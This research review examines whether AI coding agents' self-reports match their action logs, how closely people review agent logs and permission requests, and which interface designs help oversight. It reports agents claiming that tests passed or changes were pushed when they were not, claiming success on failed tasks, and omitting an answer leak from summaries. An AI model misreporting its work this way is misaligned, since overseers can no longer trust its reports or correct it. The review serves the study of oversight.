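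### Comparing the plan, the log and the self-report

The researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions, and its self-report. To make prose comparable with tool calls, they turned each record into a sequence of six possible action types, including reading, writing (which includes editing) and executing commands.

An invented session shows how the measures work. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the way a program handles dates. The agent says it will read the date file, edit it, run the tests and update the changelog, a file that lists changes to the program. It then takes six actions:

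1. Read the date file.
2. Search the project for related code, which counts as reading.
3. Edit the date file.
4. Read the calendar file.
5. Edit the calendar file.
6. Read the date file again.

Its closing message is "I fixed the date file and ran the tests."

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to. If L is the log and M is the set of logged actions that a claim refers to, then:

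Omission = 1 − |M| / |L|

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". Here the claim about the date file matches action 3, and the claim about the tests matches no action. Omission is therefore 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan, P. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the plan and the log, which is the longest series of planned steps that appears in the log in the same order, with or without other actions in between.

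Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

The plan was read, write, execute, write. The log was read, read, write, read, write, read. The longest match is read, write, write, which covers three of the four planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. But the agent skipped two steps, the execute step and the changelog update. The measure misses the second because it compares only types of action, so it counts the edit to the calendar file as the missing write.

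To measure recoverability, the researchers gave a language model only the self-report and asked it to list the actions that the text implied. They scored the list with F1, which is twice the number of correct guesses divided by the sum of guesses and logged actions. In the example, the model would probably guess one write and one execute. Only the write is correct, so F1 would be 2 × 1 / (2 + 6), or 0.25.

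Repair shows whether the self-report, R, resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The invented self-report lists a write and an execute. Both appear in the plan in that order, but only the write appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. A positive score means the self-report is closer to the plan than to the log.

### Low scores and short messages

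On average, self-reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. The language model recovered the logs with an average F1 score of 0.20.

These scores are low largely because the messages are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even a claim to have updated twelve files, so four accurate claims would cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. Recoverability scores are limited in a similar way. A model that made four guesses, all correct, would score only 0.13 against the same log.

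The researchers also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. They didn't test human readers. A developer who knows that agents usually read a file before editing it could reconstruct more of the log, though some of that reconstruction would come from experience rather than the message.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a summary must be shorter than a log, but it should still include what the reader needs. The aquarium family, for example, needed to know that the agent had guessed the youth price, but didn't need a list of every page it visited. The omission score gives both omissions the same weight.

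Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in self-reports on code that developers later changed or removed. A developer therefore can't learn much about the quality of an agent's work from how complete its self-report is.

### When the agent departs from its plan

Among the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and a log, agents left out an average of 28% of their planned steps. Self-reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log (the median repair score was zero). But repair scores rose with divergence from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents had strayed far from their plans, their self-reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work.

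Part of this relationship follows from the formulas, because repair can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan. If the agent carries out the whole plan in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the self-report that matches the plan also matches the log.

The formulas don't force self-reports to resemble plans agents abandoned, so that part of the result is still informative. The evidence is coarse, though, with six action types and about four claims per message. A self-report can also follow the order of the plan and still report the outcome correctly.

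### Claims with no check behind them

About a third of the claims in the self-reports stated an outcome, such as a fixed bug, which is one of the examples Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give. To confirm such a claim, a reader needs to find the action that checked it, and sometimes there isn't one.

| What the agent wrote | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions, in which every command was a text search through the test files. None ran the tests. |
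| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | The agent read files, made three edits and checked the status of the project. It never ran the command that uploads changes. |

The tests in the first example might have passed if someone had run them. But the agent had no result to report, and nobody could know that from the message alone.

The study can't show how common such claims are. The researchers used a language model to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model labeled 66 of these claims as supported by the log, while the hand coding labeled 36 as supported. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. The hand coding doesn't provide an error rate either, because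 the 99 claims weren't a random sample.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same collection of sessions, compared 435 self-reports with the records of the work that preceded them. One researcher judged the claims and another verified the judgements. They found that 162 of the self-reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't establish. The paper's accuracy figures for an automatic checker imply that about one in five individual claims had this problem.

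This standard is strict, since a claim can go beyond the evidence and still be true. The sessions also came from developers who chose to make their logs public, and Yang and colleagues don't present 37% as a rate for coding agents in general.

Their cases also show that a successful check in the log may not prove the agent's claim. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) that the developer wanted to update therefore stayed as it was. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live service, but the health check had examined an older version.

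Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. Once developers raised such problems, they needed a median of three more messages to resolve them.

### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions, including most of those in the other two studies. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 23% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work.

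In one case, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The 23% is a share of complaints, not of self-reports, so it leaves out false claims that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment. A developer who believes an agent's false claim that all the tests pass has no reason to complain, so the most convincing false claims may be the least likely to appear in these figures.

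Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of complaints fell, but the share involving inaccurate self-reports grew. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreported their work more often. Inaccurate self-reports made up 27% of complaints about command-line agents and 20% of complaints about agents built into a code editor, and most of the command-line sessions came later in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant. The move to command-line agents may explain part of the growth in the share.

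Anthropic's own measurements suggest that blatant misreporting has become rarer in its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in 0.18% of training episodes, an automatic classifier found that the final self-report contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the same training environments.

These figures are far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but they measure something much narrower. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear contradictions, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. Training tasks may also differ from the work developers give agents.

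### Leaving out what matters

Readers probably need to know about failures more than anything else. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service tasks in which software could check whether the agent had changed a booking or issued a refund. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts. They claimed success in their closing messages for 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks.

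The figure was only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may have exposed false claims before the conversation ended. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that checking lowered the figure. Advani identified claims of success from their wording, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample.

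Agents also write descriptions for pull requests, which reviewers may read before looking at the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch with the code in 1.7% of 23,247 descriptions. The automatic method used in the study missed almost half of the mismatches people had identified in a test sample, so the true rate could be higher. It also couldn't check claims about behaviour, such as whether tests had passed.

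The researchers classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. The most common fault was describing changes the agent hadn't made (45%), followed by leaving out significant changes (22%). Agents may be particularly weak at selecting what to include. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual changes better than people did, but that people were better at summarising a whole pull request.

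An agent can be good at reporting problems it finds but less reliable in reporting its own conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the model had to analyse data using existing code. Either the data or the way the code handled it had a flaw, and the model reported it every time.

Anthropic also tested whether models would disclose that they had seen leaked answers while solving a problem. Even when told to disclose this, Claude Mythos 5 left it out of its final summary in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen them. Readers need that information to judge the result, because a correct answer copied from a leak doesn't show that the model's method works. But when asked directly in a follow-up message, Claude models acknowledged the leak in the vast majority of cases.

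## How closely do people read logs and approval requests at work?

At work, people seldom read an agent's log from start to finish, even though the agent's closing message leaves out most of what it did. They put more effort into instructing the agent beforehand and looking at the result afterwards. When an agent asks permission to do something, they nearly always say yes.

### How developers supervise coding agents

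Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers were experienced and worked at well-funded companies, so others may well find overseeing agents harder.

The developers supervised agents in four ways. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent, often breaking a large job into small pieces. Some watched the agent as it worked, and afterwards they reviewed what it had produced.

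Developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked at a log or trace usually just glanced at it. The researchers suspect that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Developers noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When they stepped in, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one developer found it easier to stop the agent and start again with a better prompt.

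The developers talked more about reviewing the result than about any other kind of supervision. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time trying to understand a program just to change something like a font size. They also had to review all the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

So the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that each one "looked legit".

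Checking the plan but not the work is the riskiest of these shortcuts. An older assistant often produced wrong results from good plans, as He and colleagues found, and users of newer agents still complain about this. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from the expected or agreed course. That is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents stray.

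Passed tests are better evidence, though several of the developers pointed out that the tests have to cover what matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the defects that the automatic checks hadn't covered.

The developers took shortcuts on some tasks but not others. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Checking riskier work more closely is sensible, but it requires people to recognise which tasks could go badly wrong. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and the users thought the most serious kinds were also the hardest to notice. For example, excessive flattery is visible in an agent's replies, whereas an agent can bypass a security control out of the user's sight. These ratings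 are opinions about hypothetical cases, so they don't show which failures people notice in practice.

People reported more reading in a later survey. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 67% said they checked the agent's reasoning trace, log or sequence of steps, but 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short reading the reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. The survey and the earlier interviews don't necessarily conflict, because someone who occasionally glances at a log can honestly say that they check it.

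Of those surveyed, 58% wanted agents to keep a lasting record of their activity. People who rarely read such a record can still have good reason to want one in case something goes wrong.

### Attention during a single task

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use a coding agent called Cline. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. The agent had to write a script to find a particular spreadsheet in a folder and copy data from it.

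The four engineers paid most attention while planning. All of them worked to understand the request, and three carefully read the agent's plan and the conversation that led to it. Once the agent began writing and running code, two of them looked away from the laptop and around the room. Another responded to the text on the screen with the remark that became the paper's title.

At the end, they mostly checked whether the spreadsheet looked right. This partly worked. The engineer who had declined to read all the text noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until it fixed them.

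The researchers then took the code away and asked questions about it. None of the four participants could say how many functions the script contained, though a good reviewer could easily forget that. More importantly, only two understood what the first function did, and only two could analyse the code adequately and felt confident that it would handle unusual cases. A correct spreadsheet shows that the script worked on the files in that folder, but not what would happen if, for example, two files matched the description.

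The study had four participants, one task and no comparison group, so it can't show that agents cause attention to fall. The engineers also had a reason to concentrate on the plan, because they had the agent's questions to answer and could still change its course. While it was writing code, they had little to do except read.

### A right answer from the wrong method

Checking the result can fail even when the result is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group.

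The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, measuring only the middle one gives the correct average of 10, while measuring only the first gives 4.

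The lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list starting from 0, while MATLAB starts from 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

He had a quick check for some other mistakes. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if a graph of their positions doesn't show this, something has already gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and it wouldn't reveal labels that are off by one frame.

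These researchers were looking for faults because their job was to test agents. Someone using an agent to finish a paper would have less reason to question a plausible number. Reading the record could also take a long time. In another example from Passi and Singh, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

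Many products let people stop an AI agent, or they make it ask for permission. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

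Anthropic published the figures in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check by default. It was therefore arguing that people review requests badly, and it chose which evidence to present.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones by mistake, approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random without reading them also approves 97%, but will usually let all 10 harmful requests through. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99%, so a higher approval rate can come from better review.

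The difference between plans and single requests is also ambiguous. People may read plans more carefully, which would fit the findings from the interviews and the study of four engineers. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways, and users may reject one just to ask for changes. A single request is usually one small step in work the user has already agreed to.

To test whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with that of a clearly dangerous one. Nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous request.

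This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the approval rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless requests, so we don't know how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, as ordinary users do, they refused harmful ones about 11 percentage points more often.

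People did far better in an experiment where there was more to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of those seven, or about 73% overall.

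They also tolerated some kinds of overstepping more than others. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which could do little harm, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan's participants read short descriptions in everyday language, made only 18 decisions, and saw an unnecessary action every two or three requests. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request in a whole coding session. Any of these differences could explain why Yan's participants refused more, and neither experiment tested them separately.

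### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Computer users showed signs of it long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people pay attention to the permissions an app requests during installation, and that people accept consent boxes out of habit when the boxes look familiar. It also cites evidence that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

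Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous requests that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Habituation would produce this drop, but tiredness could too. Each tester saw one dangerous request, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it ruled this out.

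In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about approval requests over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default.

About 77% also said they were more careful when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. Focusing on risky requests would be a good use of limited attention if people recognised them, but most of Anthropic's testers approved one that the company considered clearly dangerous.

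Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a user's settled preference. A program that learned from someone's past clicks might infer that they were happy to share certain files, when they had only been in a hurry.

Some evidence also comes from months of real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people judged code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

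Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than well-founded trust, because they would expect reviewers who had learned to trust agents to keep inspecting the code as closely as before. But reviewers comment largely when they see problems, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and accept that it may have improved. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, which makes a general drop in standards unlikely but doesn't rule out an improvement in the agents' code.

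Reading more carefully doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a short command that runs a script can look routine because the request doesn't show the script's contents.

Other requests look harmless on their own but are harmful in context. A request to send a spreadsheet to a supplier can look fine even if the agent copied staff salaries into it ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* identifies this as a new difficulty with agents, since the action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

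### What EU law expects

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The 2024 text divides the duties between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events in logs automatically. |
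| 13 | Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively. This includes understanding its limits, spotting malfunctions, interpreting its output correctly, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping the system. |
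| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months. |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system produces.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments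 were mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time.

Most of the coding described above wouldn't count as high-risk, but it shows how hard these duties could be to fulfil. Article 14 requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't always change what they do. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues readily agreed that they usually had to trust the agent when it used an unfamiliar software library. They knew they were relying on it but lacked the knowledge to check it.

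The support that Article 26 requires could matter more, especially if it includes time. One of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." Passi and Singh recommend that organisations provide time, training and staff for oversight, and specify who has the authority to stop an agent.

The Act's most specific requirement for human checking covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify how much of a log anyone must read or how many errors they must catch. An employer could keep complete logs and appoint a trained person who approves 97% of an AI system's recommendations, but the approval rate wouldn't show whether the person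 was reading them.

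## Which changes in presentation improve people's judgement?

People who skim logs and approve nearly every request are unlikely to read more carefully just because they are told to. Designers have instead changed what people see and when they see it. Some designs make people think before they see the AI's answer. Others make the log easier to search, let people correct the work while it is going on, or connect each claim in a report to the evidence for it.

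Some tests of these designs measure how many errors people catch or how many answers they get right. Others measure only how quickly people work, how much they like the tool, or how well they feel they understand the agent. The Magentic-UI checklist made people more confident without helping them catch more errors, so good ratings alone don't show that a design improves judgement.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

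In one of the flat-price experiments, people who had already priced every flat themselves seemed better able to resist the model's large errors. Designers can build the same step into a product as a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes it harder to accept the AI's answer quickly, for example by asking for the person's own answer first or by delaying the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation for each recommendation.

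But people tended to prefer the easier systems, with which they performed worse. A company that chose its designs by user ratings would probably drop the more effective ones. The harder systems also mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, and these people already get the most out of demanding software.

Lower overreliance could mean only that people rejected more answers, both right and wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with 400 people, who answered LSAT logic questions and estimated quantities from images. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and then answered again. The researchers tried three changes to the advice: adding a disclaimer about relying on it, highlighting uncertain parts, and leaving the answer implicit so that people had to work it out from the text.

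The changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to take advice when it is right. In some contexts, people became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or not relying on it when they should have. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment doesn't test whether doing so helps. It suggests that a warning added afterwards mostly makes people more cautious.

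Asking people for their own answers first is also awkward when they have delegated the whole task to an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing as an addition to displays like their checklist. A display could ask the aquarium family which ticket prices the total depends on before showing whether the agent found them. Answering would take a few seconds and might remind them of the youth price, but this is only a guess.

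### A log that is easier to search

VibeTrace, a tool for following coding agents, replaces the scrolling log with a diagram. Each action is a point on a path, with an icon for the type of action. The point's size and shading show how long the action took and how much text the model processed. Failed actions are red. Clicking a point opens the matching part of the original record.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested its diagram on 20 people who had used coding agents. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about real sessions, five with the diagram and five with the plain log from OpenCode, the agent that VibeTrace is built on. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it.

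People got 95% of the questions right with the diagram and 76% with the plain log. They were also faster with the diagram, taking an average of 44 seconds instead of 100. Both differences were statistically significant. Few other studies of agent logs have found such a clear improvement in accuracy.

But the designers chose the sessions and wrote the questions, which is common in studies of new tools. Designers tend to ask about what their tool displays. The questions also told people what to look for, whereas someone checking an agent's work has to decide whether there is anything to look for. The Magentic-UI participants had to judge whether a result was right, which is harder than saying which command failed.

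The red marks have a similar limit, because they show only failures that the software detected. In one case, a user noticed three red points while an agent was comparing two ways of building a chat interface. The first marked a search service rejecting requests because there were too many, which had done no harm. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to write files, so it couldn't save the web page the user wanted. A guessed ticket price would not be marked red, because every action leading to it could succeed.

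The user in that case also found the cause by reading the agent's closing summary instead of following the path between the errors. That summary was right, but the 12 experienced users whom Yan and colleagues interviewed before designing VibeTrace had doubted such summaries and wanted a record based on what the agent observably did.

### Correcting the work as it happens

An early error in a spreadsheet can spread through hundreds of cells before anyone looks at it. PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel, therefore pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation of it instead of 500 highlighted cells. The user can ask about the step or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

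Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, compared PISTA with a version that did everything at once and then summarised its work. Sixteen people used both, on two financial tasks with five requirements each. They met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. On average, 2.12 problems were detected per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, and the software itself detected some of the problems.

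People did understand more of what the agent had done. When asked to explain its work, they gave an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 without, such as a formula or the reason for a change. This is better evidence than people's ratings of their own understanding, because they had to produce the explanation. They also wrote shorter instructions, averaging 13 words with PISTA and 28 without, because they could correct one step without restating the whole task. For example, one participant only had to ask PISTA to "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7".

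Participants also trusted PISTA more, but about half the requirements went unmet with either version, so the extra trust had little to do with better results. Sabouri and colleagues call this trust calibrated because people had watched the work being built. However, one participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a model's reasoning trace. Its prototype, Hippo, turns the trace into a tree of topics that people can edit, extend or prune before the model answers. Hippo also pauses to ask the user when the reasoning depends on something only they know, such as their budget for a holiday.

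Sixteen people used Hippo and an ordinary editable trace to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food. These questions have no right answer, so the study used ratings out of 7 instead of counting errors. Average ratings were higher with Hippo than with the ordinary trace for control (5.75 vs. 4.19), awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 vs. 4.69) and confidence in the decision (6.06 vs. 5.06). Caution when reading the final answer didn't differ significantly. Seven people said Hippo made them more cautious, and seven said it made them less cautious.

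Much of Hippo's benefit seems to come from its pauses. People could edit the ordinary trace too, but only four typed anything of their own, and one said they didn't know where to start. But questions also wear people out. An early version of Hippo stopped at every point in the tree and demanded too much attention, and one participant in the final study took repeated questions as a sign that "the model is not that good".

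Designers disagree about whether people should have to be present while an agent works. Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work won't provide it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) in effect counters that people delegate tasks to save attention, which they can't do if the system needs them to keep watching. The PISTA experiment can't settle this because it compared step-by-step participation with a plain summary, not with a good tool for checking finished work.

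### Connecting claims to evidence

A reader who doubts one sentence in an agent's report usually has to search the whole log for the action behind it. Several systems from 2026 aim to provide a direct link, but they differ in when they create it and what it leads to.

*TRACER* (2026) has the agent attach a source to each sentence as it writes, naming the tool call and evidence that support it. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) links numbers in a news story to the lines of code that produced them, and links background statements to articles or web pages. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) stores each claim, its evidence and the result of any check separately, so a reviewer can list every claim in a draft whose evidence is missing or whose figure differs from the one in the source.

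LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds its links from the record of a session. In one example, an agent added a function to a program that finds routes through networks. After its tests passed, the agent checked what happened when a point on the route didn't exist, added a safeguard and tested again. In its final message, it reported one passing run. LEDGER's diagram showed which behaviour each test had checked, so a reader could see what the claim of success covered.

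LEDGER copies the log faithfully, but its links can be wrong because an AI model decides which entries belong together and which support a claim. LEDGER therefore keeps the original entries one click away and describes the diagram as an aid, not a source of truth. A reader who sees a "supports" link but doesn't open it has little more evidence than the Magentic-UI participants had from a green tick.

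Some claims can't be linked to a single action. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from self-reports, about 5% were that the agent had not done something, such as changing a settings file. Checking such a claim requires the whole log. For claims of success, Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent name what it checked, under what conditions, which record supports the claim, and what remains unverified. Their example of a faithful report begins "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms". A mock client is a stand-in for the real one, so a developer can tell from the wording that the real connection is still untested.

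A link also doesn't show which claims deserve attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, had AI models read agents' logs and pick out decisions that the user should check, such as leaving incomplete records out of an analysis. Part of the test used real coding sessions, cut off just before the developer objected. Organising the log into linked groups of evidence raised the eight models' average score for identifying the decision from 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1. The models still missed a good deal, and the experiment didn't measure whether their warnings helped people.

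### Do links help readers?

HANSEL appears to be the only one of these evidence-linking systems that has been tested for whether it helps readers judge an agent's answers. It picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms applied and the relevant passages highlighted. The pages are live, so if the agent searched for flats in Highland Park when the user wanted Detroit, the user can change the location and see the right results.

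Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answers they believed correct. They had HANSEL for four of the tasks and ordinary links to the pages for the other four. They could consult the full log throughout. The counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
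| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were clearly faster with HANSEL and visited fewer pages. They were only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant, but their confidence rose by more than a point. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants used the pages to check the answer independently, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. The time saved is a benefit because people may check more often when checking is faster. But participants knew that the researchers were watching and had been told to submit correct answers, so the study can't show how often they would check at home.

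People may be much more likely to check evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 members of the public to judge an AI's verdicts on claims such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. All but three people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both for every claim. In the earlier experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, where links led to outside websites, most people never opened any.

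Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. That 38-point gap is far larger than in most of the experiments on explanations. The documents may not account for all of it, because there was no comparison group without access to them. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of using a verdict, which carried no penalty and didn't require them to find the right answer.

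Adding a written explanation didn't significantly change how often people followed right or wrong verdicts, but it reduced the share who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the evidence it describes, which is harmless only when the explanation is sound.

In early trials, some people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. If the evidence is short and clear enough, a reader may not need the AI's judgement.

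### What the better designs have in common

The designs with the most promising results give people something to compare with the AI's account. People compare it with their own answer in cognitive forcing, the recorded point of failure in VibeTrace, and the original documents in the fact-checking display. These designs also make the comparison quick, which fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when checking takes less effort. Lower effort may also explain why people located more planted errors in plain steps than in a plan followed by its execution.

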